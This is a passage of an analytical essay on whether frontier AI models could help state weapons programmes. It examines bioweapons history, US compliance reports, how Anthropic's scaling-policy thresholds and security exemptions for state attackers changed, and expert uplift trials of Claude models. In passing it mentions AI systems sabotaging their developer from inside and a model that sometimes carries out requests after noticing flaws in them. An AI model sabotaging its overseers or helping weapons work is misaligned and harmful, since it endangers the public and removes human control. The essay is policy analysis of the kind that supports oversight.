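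Advice about what not to try might be as valuable. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, recalls that in the late 1970s American officials let Iran import lasers they knew might be used for uranium enrichment research, because they thought laser enrichment would not work. He suggests that other countries may sometimes do better to let a programme waste its effort. Scientists who used a model to avoid dead ends would save time, and other countries would lose that advantage. The model would not need secret knowledge for this, but its advice would have to be good and the scientists would have to be free to follow it.

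Advice can do little about other gaps. A nuclear programme needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a model can't supply. Nor can a model give a technician years of practice. It can't make a government prioritise a programme or end a feud between two ministries, which is roughly what the American programme needed. Where scientists falsify results out of fear, a model that receives the false data will give bad advice. The government could ask a model to check its scientists' reports, but frightened scientists may learn to falsify them more convincingly.

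On the whole, this history supports the developer's side. Many of the delays came from management, politics and hands-on work, and a model that gives only advice can speed up a programme only where the programme lacks advice. But the cases don't show what fraction of its time each programme spent on each problem, and the time-saving calculation in the previous section needs that fraction. The cases therefore don't prove that a model could save less than 20%.

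### Which programmes might gain most

The argument that states already have the experts applies to the superpowers, but much less to Iraq after its purge. A regime that distrusts its scientists could give an AI model to loyal but less able staff and recover some of the expertise it had lost. These staff would still lack practical skill and still be afraid, so the gain might be modest.

Aum, at the other extreme, might have gained little because it was poorly placed to use advice. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that American talk about how easy biological weapons were to make was meant to mislead terrorists. The largest gain may therefore go to a moderately resourced state, which has laboratories and trained staff who can use advice but lacks experts in some of the fields it needs. This is a conjecture from a handful of cases, and it assumes that the government will let its scientists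 work. It suggests that a developer should test an inability claim against such states as well as against novices and top-tier states.

New technology makes the conjecture harder to assess. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects teamwork and long practice to remain necessary even as biotechnology improves. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's summary of the book, disagrees with her optimistic view that future progress won't drastically erode the barriers. Eden asks how much tacit knowledge is still needed with a tool such as CRISPR, which makes editing genes much easier. Montgomery points out that the Soviet programme had so many other problems that its failures are a poor test of what genetic engineering can do. The same caution applies to AI, because none of these programmes had anything like today's AI.

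The known cases are also a biased sample. Historians can study these programmes because they ended, or because defectors, investigators and former staff talked. A programme that worked well and stayed secret would be missing from the record, which may make weapons programmes look less competent than they are.

### What governments say about programmes today

Current official assessments cover more countries but explain less. The US State Department's (2025) annual report on compliance with arms-control agreements, published in April, covers 2024. It defines a biological warfare programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain agents for use or potential use as a weapon. The definition covers anything from a research project to a finished arsenal.

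By this definition, the department assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. It describes Russia's as "highly capable" and believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme without dismantling it and kept much of its knowledge. It also notes costly renovations in 2024 at a military institute near Moscow that once worked on viruses as weapons. If this is accurate, Russia is a nearly perfect example of a state that already has the experts.

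It is harder to tell what North Korea has and lacks. The State Department says that North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s and can genetically engineer organisms, and cites the country's own academy of sciences among its sources on genetic engineering. It also says that North Korea is still improving through foreign scientific collaboration and equipment purchases, which suggests that it has gaps to fill. *對日韓構成威脅！金正恩核彈「能打擊美國本土」 俄烏戰累積經驗* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, covers the US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told senators that North Korea keeps biological and chemical weapons for use in a conflict or an unconventional attack. Lack of money may not be what limits North Korea, since according to the assessment it stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, which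 helped pay for its nuclear and missile programmes.

The State Department is less definite about Iran and China. It believes that Iran has not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and that Iran could use legitimate medical research for this if its leaders asked. But it doesn't know whether they have ordered anyone to keep this option open. It assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and it is concerned about more recent military research on toxins. It says China probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, but probably can use publicly available AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons. The department doesn't say how much those tools would help, and advice alone would not make up for a shortage of equipment.

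These assessments show which states a developer should worry about, but they are weak evidence of what each one can do. The public version leaves out classified material, and FAS's *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for making accusations with little evidence. The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, found that the State Department first accused North Korea of having a mature offensive programme, then for nearly a decade described only its research and development infrastructure, and later returned to the original accusation. A developer who had taken North Korea's baseline from these reports would have had to revise it twice, even though the programme itself may not have changed.

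## How developers and regulators have written states into and out of their rules

Developers can rarely learn from public sources what a foreign weapons programme can do, so when they write safety rules they have to decide which states to cover and how to describe them. By the end of 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published rules built on if-then commitments, which require the company to have stated protections in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Under such rules, an inability claim is a claim that a model falls short of a particular threshold. It covers only the actors described in that threshold, so whether it applies to states at all depends on the threshold's wording.

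### Two proposed thresholds for states

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six thresholds, two of which concern a "moderately resourced state program". A model would cross the chemical and biological threshold if it enabled several such programmes to make and use weapons of mass destruction as capably as a well-funded team of the best experts could have in 2023. It would cross the cyber threshold if it enabled a programme to hack remotely as well as the leading intelligence services, especially to steal the weights of future models or disable critical infrastructure.

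Karnofsky worries that a government with a secret weapons project may find it easier and less risky to work with a model than to recruit and work with top scientists. More countries could then develop such weapons secretly. This fits the history of covert programmes, which often chose staff for loyalty over skill. He is less confident about cyber operations, where he thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker and a model might help defenders as much as attackers.

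Both thresholds, like the tiers in the template by Goemans and colleagues, leave out gains to a state that is already at the top. The weapons threshold also requires gains for several states, so a model that helped only one would stay below it. The reference to 2023 is useful, though, because it gives developers a baseline that doesn't move as experts start to use better models.

Karnofsky suggests testing for a threshold with a "limit eval", his term for the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. Testers would recruit people with roughly the skills of the staff in a second-tier programme and see whether the model helped them do safe tasks that normally require top experts. He cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in the United States challenged recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. If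 a model did well on such a test, Karnofsky says the developer should assume a strong possibility that it had crossed the threshold, because no harder practical test would remain. Failing an easier test that was a prerequisite for the hard one would be evidence of the model's inability.

A company could run much of this test, since it can hire recent PhDs. The test imitates a state's staff reasonably well, but not its classified files or the years it can devote to the work. A failure would therefore better support a claim about a programme's staff than one about the programme as a whole.

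Karnofsky also specified that if a model could help states, its safeguards and security would need to withstand state-supported attempts to steal its weights or jailbreak it (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). Anthropic's policy at first also linked a model's ability to help states with the need to protect it against them.

### CBRN-4

Anthropic's if-then commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added the CBRN-4 threshold, which a model crosses if it can "substantially uplift" the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work of moderately resourced state programmes with relevant expert teams. The uplift might come from new weapon designs, much faster work or far lower technical barriers. The wording resembles Karnofsky's, but he drew on conversations with company teams working on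 such thresholds, so either may have influenced the other.

Anthropic expected a model above CBRN-4 to need protections at AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4). Each level is a set of measures against misuse and theft. Anthropic gave detailed requirements for ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised details of ASL-4 later. In the same document, it described ASL-4 security as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries".

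Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect in May 2025, a model crosses the CBRN-4 threshold if it lets a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" approximate the capabilities of "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". A company can imitate the entry-level team in a test by hiring young biologists, giving them the model and comparing their work with that of experts.

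This definition is narrower than the threshold it represents, because the team has no chemists, physicists or nuclear engineers. It also excludes a programme that halved its development time but stayed second-rate, which would count under the threshold's general wording because that mentions faster work. Anthropic specified no time limit or budget for the team. For CBRN-3, its threshold for help to people with basic technical backgrounds, it assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year. A few-week test and a three-year test could give different results for the same model.

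Anthropic's policy listed sophisticated cyber operations as a capability to keep under assessment. It had no equivalent of Karnofsky's cyber threshold, because it set no level of capability that would trigger stronger protections.

### The exemption for states that target the company

Anthropic could protect a model at ASL-3 while it stayed far enough below CBRN-4. The ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state-sponsored programmes that attack widely without singling anyone out. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new hacking techniques or a compromised employee, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic excluded these actors because further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This security rule therefore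 contains an inability claim about states. Anthropic did not have to show that it could keep out a state that targeted it, because the model would supposedly be of little use to that state.

The testing had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the next threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", such as fine-tuning and better tools. A footnote restricts "widely accessible" to techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. But a state that can mount a targeted operation against an AI company may well have both the information and the infrastructure.

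The argument is circular. Testing with widely accessible techniques would be enough if moderately resourced groups were the only ones who could obtain the weights. But the security standard did not require keeping out better-resourced states, and the testing was used to justify that exemption. Nobody had to test the model with the resources those states have.

Other provisions made the testing stricter. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the weights, so they worked with versions that lacked safety training. They had to consider the fine-tuning, software and expert prompting available to a "realistic attacker", which could be read to include a state. They also left a safety margin for improvements that someone might make in the months after stealing the model, though Anthropic conceded that these were very difficult to estimate. If Anthropic could not confirm that a model was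 far enough from CBRN-4, ASL-3 protections were not sufficient. These provisions make the exemption more defensible, but they didn't require a test with a state's confidential data.

Better elicitation would not have justified the whole exemption either. CBRN-4 describes moderately resourced programmes, while the exemption also covered top-tier ones. A model could stay well below CBRN-4 and still save a top-tier state time, and the policy had no weapons threshold for that. Anthropic could have argued that top-tier states already have the experts. That is reasonable for a model whose main danger is helping novices, but it depends on what those states can do without the model, which tests of the model can't confirm.

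The elicitation rule also changed. The 2023 policy included specific figures, such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because specific methods go out of date. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy updates page that some tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. That was plausible for the models of 2024, but if a developer can miss public techniques, it has little reason to be confident that its tests account for secret ones.

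### Compromised insiders

Anthropic had already exempted states before version 2.2, when it clarified which attackers were in and out of scope in October 2024. The May 2025 change widened the exemption for insiders. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders in general, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic described this as a minor revision and made it in the same month that it activated ASL-3 protections.

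The company gave a separate reason for each threshold that required ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, the danger comes from many people having an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a single trick that anyone can reuse) than through theft. Few employees are also in a position to steal the weights. For AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, the concern is mostly that AI systems will sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't depend on theft.

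The CBRN-3 argument is fairly convincing about novices. If a state steals a model and keeps it secret, no more novices gain access, although the state could instead leak the weights or share them with a group it supports. But the argument doesn't cover what the state's own weapons programme might do with the model, and Anthropic still relied on the testing for that.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic (2026) explained in its February announcement of version 3.0 why it was abandoning much of this structure. It had recognised that one company would probably find some later protections difficult or impossible to achieve, such as making models highly robust against misuse by state-level actors. It had hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help, but it wrote that government action had been slow and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

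It also described a "zone of ambiguity" in its evidence. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, models more powerful than the ones it tested are available.

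The timing of the rewrite can be read less generously. Earlier that month, Anthropic had warned that it might soon be unable to rule out CBRN-4. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 protections would then have been insufficient, and the company had never fully specified ASL-4. The rewrite removed that rule shortly before it might have forced a difficult decision. However, Anthropic was open about the problem. It considered defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

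Anthropic changed the threshold in its new policy twice within a few months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) refers to "threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In May 2026, version 3.3 replaced this with a test of whether a model can substitute for scarce specialists. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, explains that change only as better tracking "the threat model of concern". The thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons are also called CB-1 and CB-2.

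| Text | Whom the model would help | What the help would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, December 2024 | Several moderately resourced state programmes | Results that match a top expert team of 2023 |
| CBRN-4, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantial uplift, such as new designs or much faster work |
| CBRN-4 working definition, May 2025 | A team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists | Capabilities close to those of a world-class state bioweapons team |
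| Version 3.1, April 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced expert-backed teams | Significant help with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| Version 3.4, July 2026 | A well-resourced team | End-to-end work that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist, on weapons at least comparable to COVID-19 |

A footnote in version 3.4 describes the team Anthropic has in mind as "a program with millions of dollars available" and help from recent doctoral graduates of leading institutions around the world. Anthropic adds that it is focusing on teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". Other footnotes give hundreds as an example of the number of world-leading specialists, and compare the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023.

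The threshold no longer includes the word "state". A small state programme would still fit the description, but so would a wealthy cult. Millions of dollars is also very little for a government. On RAND's scale, a single top-priority hacking operation can cost up to $1 billion.

Version 3.4 is stricter than version 3.1 in that weapons comparable to COVID-19 now count, but its threshold is harder to cross in other respects. The team has to be able to complete the whole process, from designing an agent to deploying it. A model that shortened half the stages of a state's programme might save years without crossing the threshold. A state that already employs one of the few hundred specialists is also outside the test, since it doesn't need a substitute.

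Anthropic's wording also relies on the assumption that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons. In the history covered in the previous section, secrecy, bad management and a lack of hands-on skill seem to have held programmes back at least as much. That history mostly concerns known agents, so Anthropic may be right about novel ones. If it is wrong, a model could replace the specialist and still leave the team stuck on another obstacle. A model could also help with the real obstacle but fail a test of whether it can replace the specialist.

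The new policy drops the threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons. This is a large omission for anyone interested in state programmes, since only states have built nuclear weapons. Chemical and biological weapons have their own rows, but cyber operations do not, and weapons development in general appears only as one example under automated research.

Version 3.4 has no equivalent of the old rule about widely accessible techniques. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Leaving out the rule removes the circular argument, but outsiders then have no written standard for how hard testers should try. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, so the July wording may change soon too.

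### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two differ greatly at the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share ideas for early detection with policymakers. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that threat actors will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the product or steal the weights. Even "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" should be unlikely to succeed, which would probably require security close to RAND's SL4.

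Under Anthropic's own plan, a model that crosses the threshold that replaced CBRN-4 could therefore keep protections designed on the assumption that the model was no use to a state that targeted it. In 2025, Anthropic had expected such a model to need ASL-4. The company may exceed its plan in practice and intends to pursue the industry recommendations where it can, but it doesn't promise to meet them alone.

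Anthropic explicitly mentions users "backed by top-tier states" only in its recommendations for automated research and development. This threshold covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose AI reaches the threshold argue convincingly that neither its product nor its stolen weights would make anyone, including a team backed by a top-tier state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

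Including top-tier states here makes some sense, because a model that can do the work of a whole research organisation could add to what even the best-equipped state can do. Anthropic also expects such a model to speed up AI progress so much that the other threats develop very quickly. But a model could help a top-tier weapons programme long before it could replace every AI researcher.

Anthropic's description of this threshold includes weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, because it considers that easier to assess and a likely strength of AI systems. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly involve automation.

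This part of the policy may have come into use, though the evidence is thin. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic has activated part of the policy. The article also mentions criticism of the company's race towards AI that can build itself, which suggests that the automated research threshold may be involved. If this reading is right, the recommendation about top-tier states already applies to an existing model.

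### The collective-action argument

Anthropic says it separates plans from recommendations because risk depends on several developers at once. It argues that if one company paused to build strong protections while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

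The argument is persuasive for states. If a state can steal a similar model from a less secure company or download one a year later, strong security at Anthropic may not deny it much. But the argument is weakest for the company with the best model, because a state can't get equivalent weights elsewhere. Anthropic partly concedes this. It promises that if it has a model that crosses the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will require a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations, and will delay development as needed while it keeps a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument.

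Techkoll reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, have criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. On that view, Anthropic can't treat the industry's pace as fixed, because it is one of the companies setting it. Similarly, if every developer used the argument, each would cite the others' weak protections as a reason not to strengthen its own.

The collective-action argument also doesn't support an inability claim, because it accepts that the model might help a state. It gives a reason to deploy the model anyway, which is that the state could get similar help elsewhere. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. A series of models could then pass one by one, as they could with a moving baseline. The 2023 baseline in the novel-weapons threshold prevents this when developers measure capability, but the decision to deploy can still depend on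 what other companies offer.

If marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. In these reports, due every three to six months, the company must discuss whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the standards it recommends to the industry. Readers could then see Anthropic admit that protection against states falls short, which it didn't have to do under the exemption in version 2.2, but the admission wouldn't stop it from deploying the model.

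Anthropic's plans for testing its safeguards raise a similar question about who can stand in for a state. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of developing better ways to find jailbreaks, in the hope of staying ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors". The company measured success against the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks, and announced in October 2026 that it had met the goal. The result is useful, and the company presented it as a step towards resisting states, but a state team may have more time and money than bounty hunters and has no reason to report what it finds.

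### Whom other rules cover

Other developers' first rules focused on individuals. Karnofsky quotes a Google DeepMind threshold for helping a "non-expert" develop known biological threats. OpenAI's covered a model that helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field, but also one that "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector". Anthropic, in its original policy, expected the risk to rise first from non-state attackers. OpenAI's wording is the most relevant to states because the expert could work for a government, but it describes one person's ability, not a programme's staff and resources.

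The tests in those early policies were also fairly easy, such as whether a model could answer questions about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky thought this practical at the time, because a model that failed easy tests was far from dangerous under almost any reading of the thresholds. Such a failure would also have been some evidence that the model couldn't help a state, if only because the models knew so little. As models improve, developers need harder tests, and it matters much more whether "expert" means a postdoctoral researcher or a national laboratory. These wordings date from 2023 and 2024, and the companies' current commitments may differ.

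The European Union's code of practice ties elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers, which has the advantage that elicitation should improve as attackers do. Taken literally, the code could require state-level testing, but what it requires in practice depends on whom a developer counts as a potential misuser. A developer that lists only novices and criminals could comply with modest elicitation. If it lists states, it would have to match methods it can't see. Anthropic's term "realistic attacker" left the same room for interpretation in 2025. Zhang's proposal that developers publish a profile of the threat actor before testing would at least show which attackers they had considered.

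### Whether states are a matter for governments

A developer might argue that it shouldn't have to account for states, because governments have intelligence agencies, sanctions, export controls and treaties, and companies don't. Anthropic doesn't go that far, but it thinks the strongest protections need government help. It cites RAND's view that security against the most capable states is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community. Governments are also better placed to judge what a foreign programme would gain from a model, and the United States already tests some models in classified settings.

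But a government can't do most of this without the developer, who holds the weights, runs the service and decides when to release a model. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He also proposes principles for legislation, so he evidently thinks governments have a role too.

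The industry recommendations in version 3.4 would give most of the work to independent bodies with authority over all the leading developers. These bodies would decide who has to argue that a system is safe and whether the argument is good enough, and countries would try to agree on standards of evidence. Anthropic adds that actors under a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Security would then have to be strong enough to stop the most capable actor outside the regime. If a major power stayed out, developers would still have to defend against a top-tier state.

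Until such a regime exists, a developer that leaves threats from states to governments excludes them from its safety case, as Anthropic in effect did when it excluded targeted state attacks from ASL-3. That can be a reasonable division of labour if a government has agreed to do the work. But the developer can't then cite the same safety case as evidence that its model would be useless to a state.

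## What tests with experts show about help to skilled teams

A company can't test its model with a foreign weapons programme, but it can hire people with some of the same skills. Anthropic has published several rounds of tests with experts since May 2025. In the first, it confidently ruled out substantial help to state programmes. Thirteen months later, it still placed its best model below the relevant threshold, but warned that the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. The reliability of these conclusions depends partly on how closely the tests resembled a controlled trial.

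### What a controlled trial can measure

The standard way to measure uplift is to assign people at random to work with or without a model, give everyone the same task and compare how well they do. Random assignment spreads differences in skill and effort across both groups, so a large gap between their results probably comes from the model.

A test of uplift needs a task of the right difficulty. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, so the model had little room to help.

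Few participants succeeded in Hong and colleagues' randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI models succeeded, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. The trial gives no reason to think that the models helped novices complete the whole task, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

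Another difficulty is that uplift is measured as a ratio, which can't be large when people already score well without the model. To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with the model scored 63% on average and people with only the internet scored 25%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic considered uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and took five times as a sign of significant additional risk. But with the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only four times. If skilled people scored 60% on their own, a perfect score with the model would be an uplift of only 1.67 times, so a developer who applied the novice thresholds to them could never find the model dangerous.

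A trial with teams like those in a weapons programme would also need to be very large. Suppose teams of three succeed at a hard task 50% of the time without a model and 70% with one. Researchers would need about 90 teams in each group, or roughly 540 skilled people in total, to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting that difference. These people would have to work for months on a harmless, legal task that is difficult enough to resemble weapons research.

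Smaller trials can detect very large effects. If a model raised the success rate from 20% to 90%, about twenty teams would probably be enough to show it. But an inability claim must also rule out moderate effects, because a moderate gain could matter a great deal to a programme that already has most of what it needs.

### One expert over two days

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model falls below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which are meant to show that it has crossed one. Most of the tests of Claude Opus 4 were rule-out tests, the kind an inability claim needs. Anthropic used them to rule out CBRN-4, its threshold for help to state programmes.

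Only one of the CBRN-4 tests involved a person. An expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing weapon ideas and designs with versions of the model that had no safety training. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged the model about as capable as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had been far from the threshold.

The other evidence came from automated tests. On four of six sets of computational biology tasks, the model scored clearly below the level of concern. On the other two, many of its answers exceeded that level, although some of the tasks could be partly answered from published literature. Anthropic also used questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, as a weak stand-in for the creativity that a novel weapon would require. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1, compared with 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. SecureBio,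 which wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 0.1.

Anthropic didn't treat the creativity score as strong evidence. Nobody knew what score would be dangerous, and the company worried that comparing each model with the last could hide gradual progress past the threshold. The same worry applies to the expert's verdict, which also relied on a comparison with the previous model.

The way Anthropic calculated the creativity score also matters for states. If it had counted the best of 30 attempts at each question, the model would have scored 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average because a hypothetical adversary would not be able to tell which answers were right. This is reasonable for a novice, but a state's scientists could reject many of the bad answers on reading them and test others in a laboratory. For them, the appropriate score is probably between 0.45 and 0.81, and a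 test of the model alone can't show where in that range it falls.

CBRN-4 covered four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic's own tests covered only biological ones. Anthropic drew on analysis by the British and American AI institutes for chemical weapons, and relied on a US government agency for nuclear and radiological ones. Its overall verdict may well have been right, since the model often failed at the relevant biology. But two days with one expert is weak evidence about what a state's team could do in a year, and Anthropic's confidence seems to have come mostly from its belief that the model was far below the threshold.

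### Larger panels and less confidence

By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic was also running a virology uplift trial for the state-level threshold and red teaming for it with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Anthropic still made a clear inability claim in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to "already well-resourced actors" trying to produce novel chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk as low, but with substantial uncertainty. This claim was important because the only current measure Anthropic listed against novel weapons was to keep monitoring what its models could do.

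Anthropic stopped making that claim in June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the two as versions of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards that block risky biology and hacking. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5 and releases it only to vetted partners. It ran more tests with skilled people than it had for Claude Opus 4, and was less sure of the result.

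| Model | Tests with skilled people | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | One expert, two days | CBRN-4 confidently ruled out |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Expert panels; five biology teams of three; ten chemists; six biologists paired with model experts for 16 hours | Below CB-2, but a "much less clear and obvious judgment" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Expert panels; five biologists paired with model experts for 16 hours | Below CB-2 |

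To test Mythos 5, Anthropic had five biology teams develop scenarios for a catastrophic attack. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. The participants rated the uplift themselves, so the ratings may reflect how helpful the model seemed more than how much it improved the plans.

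The chemistry trial did have a control group. Seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet, and those with the model did significantly better. But one unusually weak chemist in a control group of three could account for much of the difference.

Anthropic thought the strongest single sign of CB-2 capability came from an exercise on protecting crops. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalists' teams outscored all three specialists' teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

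If the six teams had finished in random order, generalist teams would have taken the top two places one time in five. So the exercise is weak evidence that generalists did better, and somewhat stronger evidence that specialist knowledge no longer gave a large advantage. But every team had the model, so the scores don't show how much it improved anyone's work. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. That would be about 36 times as long as the teams took, but it is a guess by experts who had no comparable plans from teams without the model.

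Automated tests gave a similar impression. One task was to predict and design RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. Mythos 5 beat three-quarters of the 57 skilled human participants at design and 90% at prediction. Anthropic considers such skill necessary but not sufficient for designing novel agents.

### How Mythos 5 can help a state and stay below CB-2

Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It expected the model to speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and to materially improve their chances of success. Yet it concluded that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold. Under the wording then in force, a model crossed CB-2 only if it could replace scarce world-leading specialists across the whole process from design to deployment, so a model could help a team a great deal without crossing it.

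In an invented example, a project has five independent stages, and a team has a 60% chance of succeeding at each. The team's chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. If a model raises the chance to 80% at three of the stages, the overall chance becomes 0.8³ × 0.6², or about 18.4%. The team is now more than twice as likely to succeed, but it still needs outside specialists for the two stages where the model didn't help.

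Anthropic would have found it harder to rule out CBRN-4 for Mythos 5 under the original wording, which counted greatly speeding up a state programme as substantial uplift. It could have argued that the model still didn't meet its narrower working definition from May 2025, which concerned only entry-level biologists. But the company had switched to the replacement test only a month before it published the card, and the new wording may have changed its conclusion.

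Anthropic reached this verdict mainly because Mythos 5 was weak at coming up with original ideas and had poor strategic judgement. It tended to accept the user's framing, produced over-optimistic plans, and sometimes carried out requests even after noticing a flaw in them. These weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace a leading scientist, but they matter much less to a state that already employs good scientists, who can supply the ideas and reject the bad plans.

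Anthropic also supported its verdict by noting that getting the most out of the model took substantial scientific expertise, substantial skill with language models and often repeated attempts, and that performance fell off quickly without them. That is reassuring about most users, but a state programme could provide all of this. Anthropic also expected that better software and prompting could reduce some of the model's faults, such as made-up citations and forgotten instructions in long sessions. Its observation that AI tends to do worse in practice than on well-defined tests is more relevant to states, since their scientists would face the same messy problems as everyone else. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, so the tests may have overstated its usefulness as well as understated it.

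A threshold that covers the whole process also favours a verdict of "not crossed". A developer can reach that verdict by finding one clear weakness in the model, but showing that the model has crossed the threshold requires evidence about every stage, and some stages are too dangerous to test. A developer could reduce this imbalance by also setting warning levels for measurable things, such as how much time a team saves or how often an expert has to correct the model.

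In June, before Fable 5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic gave it new filters that restrict advanced biology and planned to let vetted researchers use the full capabilities. Anthropic said that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could still have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model's biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were currently making this a priority, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

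Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* linked this concern to existing programmes, citing the US intelligence agencies' finding that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical programmes. It said that access to the raw capabilities of the most advanced models could speed these programmes up. The June verdict is therefore a claim that Mythos 5 cannot replace certain scientists, and it does not mean that the model can't help a state.

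### The verdict on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5, released in July, below CB-2. In September, it placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 as well, having found it modestly more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's reasons had barely changed. The model rarely produced new ideas, was poor at judging strategy, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would notice.

Experts rated the model's uplift on a scale from 0 to 4 after using it to develop attack scenarios.

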